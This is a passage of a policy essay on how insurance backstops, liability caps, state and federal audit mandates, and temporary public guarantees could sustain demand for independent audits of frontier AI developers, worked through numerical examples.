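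| Main duty | Operators must buy the insurance and contribute after an accident | Insurers must offer terrorism cover | Member insurers must offer cover to commercial property customers that ask for it |
| What the state charges | It once charged operators for an indemnity | Nothing in advance, but it may recover its money later | A fee for its guarantee |

Congress passed Price-Anderson in 1957 because utilities would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Insurers formed a joint company, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk. Its engineers inspect the plants, and operators whose plants score badly pay a surcharge. Trout reports that the scores match the findings of the public regulator and of the industry's own safety institute fairly well, which suggests that the inspections detect real differences between plants.

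The industry layer may also have encouraged operators to watch each other. The blogger Reddy argues that operators set up their safety institute partly because another company's negligence could cost them money. But they set it up in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, which gave them other good reasons to act.

Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have since fallen by more than 90%. Trout gives insurers part of the credit, but a strict public regulator inspected the same plants, so nobody can tell how much the insurers contributed. Private insurers now keep more of the nuclear risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. But the most they will cover, adjusted for inflation, has not grown substantially since 1957, and after almost 70 years of state support the private market still could not cover a nuclear disaster by itself.

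Under TRIA, the protected companies have to do much less, and nobody has to inspect the insured buildings. Suppose an insurer with $500 million of relevant premiums faces $1 billion of claims after a terrorist attack large enough to trigger the scheme. The insurer pays the first $100 million and a fifth of the remaining $900 million, or $280 million in total, and the government pays the other $720 million.

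Every year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI and notes that TRIA costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. To estimate its losses, an insurer would need to know how an AI model could fail and who depends on it, and an audit could supply some of that information.

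Carpenter and colleagues also cite two official reviews that credit TRIA with strengthening the private market for terrorism insurance. But the coalition report that CSIS discusses warns that TRIA works as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. Both can be true, because insurers will sell more cover if the government carries the worst losses for free.

Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. Insurers pay into its fund, and since 2015 Pool Re has also bought protection from private reinsurers, so some private capacity has returned. Pool Re shows that a state can charge for a backstop, but terrorism insurance depends much less on inspections than nuclear insurance does. Of the three, only Price-Anderson is a good precedent for using a backstop to support AI audits.

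### Trout's plan: a mutual first

A mutual is a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Trout wants frontier developers to form one and insure each other against catastrophes. Each would pay a premium based on its risks and the scale of its work, and the mutual would return any surplus. It could borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry does. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani add that the mutual could review members' accidents and pay for shared safety research.

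The government would only need to signal that it did not object. American law already exempts much of the insurance business from federal competition rules, but a mutual still could not exclude a rival developer without good reason.

If developers did not form a mutual, the government would make catastrophe cover compulsory and push insurers into a joint underwriting company, like the one for nuclear plants. Trout expects this to raise premiums and make the relationship with developers more hostile. The threat might therefore persuade developers to form a mutual.

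Compulsory cover can easily go wrong. If the law required many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, Trout expects that insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could and wait for claims data instead of studying the risks. He also expects that large developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. He prefers a rule for the few leading developers that requires at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, bans captives and accepts only financially strong insurers.

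In the $4 billion example, a mutual could replace both the private insurers and the industry pool. It would then cover $2.45 billion of the loss. An audit that halved the chance of the accident would save it $12.25 million a year on average, so it would have good reason to buy the $2.8 million audit for its member. Without a mutual, that saving is split between several insurers and five developers, and perhaps none of them would want to pay for the whole audit.

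A mutual of five developers would still be fragile. One accident could use up the money meant for all five, and a fault shared by several models could cause losses for several developers at once. Trout concedes that pooling does little to spread such risks and defends the mutual mainly as a way to prevent accidents.

The members might also agree to hold each other to low standards. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout warns that a single insurer covering the whole industry could therefore limit its payments by keeping common standards low. Strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it was not negligent, would remove this incentive.

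An AI insurance mutual might not hire outside auditors. American Nuclear Insurers employs its own engineers, and an AI mutual could do the same. Its engineers would inspect developers more often, but independent auditors would gain no customers and the public might never see the results. A government that wanted an audit market would have to require independent audits and public summaries.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

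No government appears to have created a backstop for catastrophic AI losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a scheme for frontier AI in the United States that combines compulsory private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act but introduce it in stages, after collecting data on AI incidents. It also recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safeguards.

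CSIS argues that its backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right about private insurance, because the state would never have to pay. But developers may take more risks as soon as the state promises to pay. In the example, that promise makes the audit a bad purchase for the developer even in years without an accident.

Some people in the industry have also called for a federal backstop, according to Hindustan Times. The American government would rather make developers pay. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies wanted an exemption from liability, and told Congress not to give them "a blank check on liability" (FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). FedScoop notes that Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a narrower waiver to let companies discuss safety with each other, while OpenAI had earlier supported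 an Illinois bill to limit liability for AI harms.

A backstop need not conflict with Bessent's position if developers remain liable and pay a fair fee. But the administration's plans are still vague. Eastland reports that in October a new White House task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm, but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

China has gone further in supporting AI insurance, though its aim is to speed up AI adoption. In March 2026, four government bodies called for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance in priority industries, including AI, starting in three regions. CSIS does not mention an audit requirement.

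Developers could also provide the last layer themselves. Lawfare published a proposal to make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them causes but cannot pay for. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) explains that this would give them a reason to monitor each other and perhaps form mutuals. If the industry pool covered the state's $1.5 billion in the example, each of the five developers would pay $700 million and taxpayers would pay nothing. That would strengthen the case for auditing rivals, but another developer's accident might bankrupt a smaller developer.

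### Can the state set a fair price?

To charge a fee that matches the risk, the state must estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened. For nuclear power in the 1970s, the official estimate of accident risk was much lower than the insurers' estimate, which was more accurate. If the state made the same mistake with its $1.5 billion layer of AI insurance, and assumed one accident in 20,000 years instead of one in 400, it would charge $75,000 a year when the fair price was $3.75 million.

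Insurers' prices could help the state set its own. If insurers charged 6% of the limit for the layer below, the state could ask whether its own layer should be much cheaper. It should be somewhat cheaper because only larger accidents reach it, but part of the 6% would also be a charge for uncertainty. The state could learn more by selling a small part of its layer as catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* considers such markets for AI, though investors would have no better record of past losses than insurers do.

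TRIA avoids the problem by collecting money afterwards, through surcharges on commercial insurance premiums. For AI, the state could recover its $1.5 billion by charging each of the five developers $30 million a year for ten years, ignoring interest. The state would not need to predict the accident, but careful and careless developers would pay the same unless the levy took audits into account. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would also have to pay its share.

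A fee set at the wrong level can still support audits if the discount for them is large enough. Suppose the yearly chance of the $4 billion accident is really 0.1% and an audit halves it. The state saves only $750,000 a year, so a fair discount, equal to that saving, would not persuade the developer to spend $2.8 million. This accident alone would not justify the audit's cost to society either, since the audit would prevent only $2 million of expected losses. The case for the audit would depend on the other harms it prevented.

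Requiring audits avoids this dependence on the discount, gives auditors steadier work, and suits a state that knows too little to set an accurate fee. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory liability insurance would create a party that loses money if an assessment is wrong. A state backstop weakens that advantage if the private layers are too small, because the insurer doesn't pay for losses above its limit and so has little reason to prevent them. The state would therefore do better to require audits, charge a rough fee, and keep large private layers below its own.

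### Caps on liability

A backstop pays for large losses, while a liability cap limits how much the developer owes for them. Suppose the cap were $2.5 billion. With a 1% yearly chance of the $4 billion accident, it would save a developer that could afford the full damages an average of $15 million a year. Taxpayers would pay for this subsidy if the government compensated the victims for the other $1.5 billion; otherwise, the victims would.

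A developer with only $1 billion would gain nothing from this cap, because it could never have paid $2.5 billion. The subsidy would therefore go mainly to the richest companies, and it would not appear in any government budget. Charging them $15 million a year for the cap would remove the subsidy in this example, but the state would again need to know the chance of an accident to set the charge.

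Trout says a cap makes insurance cheaper, and he thinks a high one would do little harm because companies probably stop adding precautions once the potential damage passes a certain level. For an uninsured developer with enough money, the $2.5 billion cap would reduce the yearly benefit of the audit from $20 million to $12.5 million, still far more than the audit costs. A $500 million cap would reduce it to $2.5 million, and the developer would no longer buy the audit.

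The state could also offer a liability cap only to developers that pass an audit. The SAFETY Act, an American law of 2002, gives sellers of government-vetted anti-terrorism technology some protection from liability. For a rich AI developer whose audit halved the chance of the accident, the $2.5 billion cap would save another $7.5 million a year, easily enough to justify a $2.8 million audit. But an auditor that wrongly passed a developer would expose the public to harm that nobody had to pay for, so the state should withdraw the cap from any developer that misled its auditor.

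## What sustains demand after public support ends

In the running example, an audit costs $2.8 million when five developers each buy one a year. If an audit is worth only $1.5 million to a developer, something else has to add $1.3 million a year to that value before public support can stop. The table shows how large each likely source would have to be to close the gap on its own.

| Force | What would add $1.3 million a year | How it could lapse |
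|---|---|---|
| Fine for having no audit | A $3 million fine with at least a 43% chance of having to pay it | Repeal, a federal override or weak enforcement |
| Lost sales | $6.5 million of sales, at a profit margin of 20% | Customers accept an indemnity, or find no audited rival to switch to |
| Dearer insurance | $130 million of cover, on the assumptions used earlier | Insurers compete by asking fewer questions |
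| Investors | A return 0.013 percentage points lower on $10 billion of capital | A boom in which investors stop worrying about risk |
| Liability | The developer bears 28% of the harm from an accident instead of 15% | Liability caps, or contracts that shift losses to customers |

These forces can also combine to provide $1.3 million. Avoiding a 20% chance of a $3 million fine is worth $0.6 million, $2 million of extra sales adds $0.4 million in profit, and a 1% saving on $30 million of insurance cover adds $0.3 million. None of these amounts is large for a frontier developer. But if only three developers buy, the price rises to $3.33 million and the gap grows to $1.83 million.

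Investors could close the gap most cheaply, since a hundredth of a percentage point is too small for anyone to notice in a funding round. But they would first have to believe that they can learn something about their investment from an audit. Tomei and colleagues list investors' due diligence among the market forces that could make AI safer, but they don't claim that markets alone would protect the public. Investors, like companies, tend to underrate risk in periods of hype, so their demand for audits would be weakest when developers were expanding fastest.

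A bank can refuse to buy from unaudited developers only if at least one developer has an audit. Once two or three do, the bank's threat is credible, and other developers may get audited too. Customers are therefore more likely to keep a market going than to start one, and the same is true of insurers, for the reasons given earlier. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buying AI should require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would at least give insurers more developers to question.

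Higher insurance premiums may change behaviour. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial property owners who responded to them by installing new roofs. But a roof lasts for decades, while an AI developer would have to buy an audit every year.

Developers can also promise to be audited. A White House accord on outside auditors came in September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Such a promise gives a developer more reason to be audited because breaking it would be embarrassing, but that embarrassment is hard to measure and tends to fade. Embedding an evaluator also doesn't necessarily make the developer a paying customer, since a philanthropist could cover the evaluator's salary. An auditor cannot borrow $20 million against a pledge, but it could if five developers turned their pledges into five-year contracts at $2.8 million a year.

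### Illinois from 2028

Illinois has the firmest legal requirement for independent AI audits in the United States. The other two states with frontier AI laws, California and New York, do not require them, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each "large frontier developer" to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

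The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The framework must cover risks from models the developer uses only internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on this framework and on related reports and public statements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, explains any material deviations and describes the audit methods. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

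The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, although the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a developer could probably comply by buying something close to an AAL-1 audit.

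A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. In the example, a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would raise the value of an audit from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, which is still less than its price. But the attorney general might count the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations, and a large company would have other reasons not to break the law openly.

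But the fine won't make a developer buy a rigorous audit if a cheaper one satisfies the law. Suppose a basic review costs $500,000 and is worth $400,000 to the developer in sales and reputation. The developer takes a net loss of $100,000 on the review, compared with $1.3 million on the rigorous audit. Either one avoids the fine, so it buys the review. Raising the fine to $100 million would not change that choice.

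A mandate sustains demand for rigorous audits only if it requires them. If seven large developers each bought a $500,000 review, they would spend $3.5 million a year, a quarter of the $14 million the auditor in the example needs from its five clients. The Illinois duty may therefore keep several small audit firms in business without supporting even one firm that can do more demanding work.

### California's voluntary scheme

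California has focused on who may call themselves an auditor. The law signed in September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show technical expertise, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The agency can suspend auditors for reasons such as careless documentation or lapses in cybersecurity.

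The law states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. The law can make an audit more valuable only indirectly, by helping customers, insurers and judges recognise a competent auditor.

An earlier version of the law might have done more to support rigorous audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for developers that went well beyond the minimum. A customer or an insurer could then have asked for the advanced standard by name, but the law that passed has no such tiers.

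A companion law, AB 1405, restricts supply. The agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell a "covered" AI audit in the state without registering (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)). Under SB 813, a covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with California law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a client during an audit. Legislators dropped a rule in earlier drafts that would have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

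The first Illinois audits are due in the same month as California's deadline for its criteria, and a year before California has to open its registry. Developers will therefore choose their first Illinois auditors without an official list from either state.

### The European Code and the missing evaluator

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for something closer to model testing. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine models that could pose systemic risks. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act. Under the Act, a provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion of turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, about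 a hundred times the highest Illinois fine.

The Code makes two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It also does not need them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

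The exception for a failed search is reasonable, since a company can't hire an evaluator if none is available. But a shortage of evaluators then weakens the demand that would end it, because developers have less reason to pay generously or sign long contracts if a failed search excuses them. Public support could break this cycle, because a developer can't say it found no one once even one qualified evaluator is available. This is a stronger argument for temporary support than anything in the Illinois law.

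An evaluator under the Code looks mainly at a model and its safeguards, while a full audit also covers the company that runs them. Evaluation work under the Code could pay for the testing staff and secure equipment that an auditor needs without covering the cost of examining governance.

### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress could cancel the Illinois duty before the first audit is carried out, but had not done so as of early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the previous year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a White House framework and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute.

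States can give way to federal pressure without a court ruling against them. The executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. After the department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law based on notices before any court had ruled. A Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An auditor deciding whether to invest in 2027 has to consider that Illinois might also give way.

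The most important proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state audit duties with a federal one. Introduced in July 2026, it would require large developers to undergo an annual independent compliance audit, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its two lead sponsors. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* says these audits would start within a year, or 90 days after a developer qualifies. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the very largest developers would also face continuing assessments by licensed verifiers, who would judge whether the developers' frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. These assessments would go further than the Illinois audit and create demand for rigorous auditing.

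Fathom, a non-profit that helps fund AVERI, welcomed the bill as a way to build "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Because the market has room for only one or two rigorous auditors, much of the competition would have to come from the cheaper compliance audits.

The sponsors wanted one national auditing standard to prevent what the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, a lead sponsor, calls a patchwork of state rules. The bill's July text would therefore stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Courts might have to decide whether this ban covers a law Illinois passed earlier.

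On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that she may proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, which improves her version's prospects.

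Legislation may still take a long time. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December debate where Utah legislator Doug Fiefia and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. The head of a technology trade group expected some movement but not necessarily anything comprehensive, and said that legislators should first define what an AI audit measures. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back, and his colleagues are considering whether to make audits compulsory and what to do about companies that pick their own auditors.

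Illinois will let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. This protects demand for audits if Congress passes a weak law that leaves state rules in place, but not if Congress expressly forbids states to require audits. Illinois may have few allies in opposing such a ban. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to handle AI risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, and most of the risks that a frontier audit covers are of that kind.

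Some audit requirement will probably be in force in 2028, either in Illinois alone or nationwide. A rigorous auditor's income depends on how demanding that requirement is, which is much less certain.

### Why New York City's law produced few audits

New York City has already tried an AI audit mandate on a much smaller scale. It began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

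Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The more than 370 employers with no public audit report may not all have broken the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its score replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, so one that says its recruiters make the real decisions can conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. The researchers called this situation "null compliance".

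Enforcement did little to clear up the doubt. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge had relied on complaints and received only two in about two years. Few candidates know that software has rejected them, so few could complain. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

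The fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year could cost an employer over $500,000. Employers that expected to pay would have bought audits, but hardly any had reason to expect it. Publishing an audit was also risky, because one that revealed bias could help a rejected candidate sue.

Illinois will probably avoid most of these failures. Its scheme will cover only a handful of companies, and the measures that determine which ones are harder to dispute than a recruiter's role. The state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statements it requires from 2027, so a missing audit report will be easy to notice. Developers must also pay the state's costs of running the scheme, so supervision will depend less on each year's budget.

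A reporter could check the compliance of seven developers in an afternoon, but judging the quality of their audits would take experts with access to the files the auditors used.

### Liability relief for audited developers

A liability cap for audited developers matters only in very large accidents, but a government could also reduce what these developers owe in ordinary lawsuits. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and property damage. The safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues propose would instead protect auditors and researchers, without changing the developer's own liability.

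Supporters of relief can point out that it needs no public budget and appeals to the companies with the most to lose. If a developer expects to pay $13 million a year in damages and legal costs, a defence that reduced this by a tenth would be worth $1.3 million, the amount the example requires. The developer would have a reason to buy an audit every year as long as the law remained in force. Relief could also make developers less afraid that an auditor's written findings will be used against them in court.

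The main objection to relief is that it rewards shallow audits, for the same reason a fine does. If any certificate brings the $1.3 million, the $500,000 review leaves the developer $1.2 million better off, while the $2.8 million audit only breaks even. Auditors would compete to offer the cheapest review a court would accept, and developers would gain protection from claims without becoming much safer.

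Relief also weakens one of the developer's reasons to prevent accidents. In the accident example, if relief cut the developer's share of the harm from 15% to 10%, the audit's value as a precaution would fall from $1.5 million to $1 million. The relief would then have to be worth $1.8 million to make up the difference, and most of the developer's gain would come at the victims' expense.

Legislators could limit the damage by granting relief only for audits at AAL-2 or above, and only for risks the auditor examined. Like a liability cap, the relief should end if the developer misled its auditor. It should also end if the developer changes the model enough to make the findings unreliable. If the $500,000 review earned no relief, the prospect of relief would give the developer no reason to prefer it.

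The California law that passed takes a more cautious approach. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can therefore give a careful audit more weight than a superficial one. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored its findings, which seems right. But developers cannot calculate in advance what such a rule is worth to them, so it will probably raise the price they are willing to pay for audits less than a firm promise of relief would.

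### A guarantee before the 2028 duty

The auditor in the example would have to start setting up in 2027 to be ready for the first Illinois audits. A revenue guarantee for that year alone would cost at most $4 million, a fifth of the set-up cost. If five developers bought audits at $2.8 million each from January 2028, the government would pay nothing more.

On those terms, the guarantee would be worth the $4 million even if it had only a one-in-nine chance of bringing the audits forward by a year. Five audits a year would cost $14 million and, on the assumption used earlier, prevent $50 million of expected harm, so the public would gain $36 million for each year the guarantee brought them forward.

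That calculation assumes that developers will want rigorous audits. If the Illinois duty leads them to buy basic $500,000 reviews instead, the auditor that spent $20 million will have no more customers in 2028 than in 2027. The government would then have to extend the guarantee or let the auditor close. Basic reviews need no guarantee, since auditors can spend far less before they start selling them. A guarantee would therefore mostly be a waste as a bridge to the Illinois law in its present form.

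Public support would be more useful as a bridge to a stricter duty, such as the assessments of the largest developers in the FRONTIER Act, or to the European Code, where the availability of a qualified evaluator removes an excuse for not using one. A government that didn't want to rely on Congress could wait to provide support until three developers had signed contracts for AAL-2 audits that ran beyond January 2028. Some developers will resist signing, because a company that must buy an audit in 2028 has a reason to put off buying one in 2027.

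A government could also insure auditors against a reversal like the Pentagon's suspension of its cybersecurity rule. Suppose an auditor enters the market because of a strict duty, sells five audits a year at $2.8 million each, and recovers $8 million of its $20 million set-up cost in two years. If legislators then repealed the duty, the government would pay the remaining $12 million. If the chance of repeal at that point were 25%, the expected cost to the government would be $3 million.

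A promise to compensate auditors if the law changes costs a government little unless that happens, so it discourages politicians from changing their minds. But a state that offered it would also have to pay for changes made by Congress, which it doesn't control. Auditors should be paid only if they have found too few other customers. Otherwise, the state would also reward firms whose clients had decided to stay.

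### Support that falls on a published schedule

If developers, auditors and officials know from the start when a guarantee will end, auditors can plan for it and developers have less reason to wait for a better offer. The table applies a declining guarantee to the running example. Each year, the government covers a smaller share of the set-up cost that sales leave unpaid, with each audit sold valued at $2.8 million.

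| Year | Share covered | State pays if buyers rise from one to five | State pays if buyers stay at two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | $2.4 million | $1.8 million |
| 2 | 75% | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| 3 | 50% | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| 4 | 25% | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| 5 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | | $5.2 million | $5.4 million |

The government spends almost the same amount whether the market succeeds or fails, so the programme's cost can't be used to judge its success. If no developer ever bought an audit, the government would lose $9 million, compared with $15 million under a guarantee that stayed at 75% for five years.

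That saving shifts risk to the auditor. Suppose an auditor charges $3 million and expects either five buyers or two. With constant 75% cover, it would need a one-in-six chance of five buyers to break even on average. Under the declining schedule, it would lose $4.6 million with two buyers, so it would need a chance of nearly one in two. A steeper schedule would protect taxpayers better but might leave the market without an auditor.

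Ending the guarantee as soon as enough developers are buying audits would penalize the auditor for growing. At 75% cover and a fee of $2.8 million, an auditor with three clients loses $0.4 million a year. If a fourth client ended the guarantee at once, the loss would rise to $0.8 million, and the auditor would do better to turn the client away. The government should instead reduce the guarantee on schedule, and bring the next reduction forward in response to good results only after a year's notice.

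Those results should be hard to fake. One test is whether at least four developers have renewed at the full fee with their own money. Four is the minimum in the example when an audit is worth $3 million. Renewals matter more than first purchases because a developer that renews already knows what it got from the earlier audit. The number of audits is a poorer measure by itself, since a developer may buy one to please the government or because a grant pays for it.

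A second auditor would also be valuable, but at the example's costs there are too few large developers to support two. If free public tools and shared facilities halved each auditor's set-up cost to $10 million, two auditors could split five buyers and still break even at $2.8 million. Until then, a reasonable test is whether another accredited organisation has the staff and access to repeat an audit or take over if the existing auditor fails.

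Insurers are the easiest source of demand to count but also the easiest to misjudge, because an underwriter that files an audit report without reading it adds no demand. The government should count an insurer only if it can show that a report changed a premium, a limit or a condition of cover, and if the developer doesn't own it. Two such insurers would be a modest target, but meeting it would mean that the reports had financial value to someone other than the government.

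The schedule should also state what happens if the tests are not met. Auditors will ask for an extension, and governments often grant one. Britain, for example, was still auctioning contracts for offshore wind twelve years after it began. If fewer than four developers have renewed by the end of the fourth year, the most likely explanation is that audits are worth closer to $1.5 million to them than to $3 million, and another year of the guarantee won't change that. The government would then have to require AAL-2 audits by law, pay for them permanently from a levy or a public budget, or accept the cheaper reviews that developers buy on their own.
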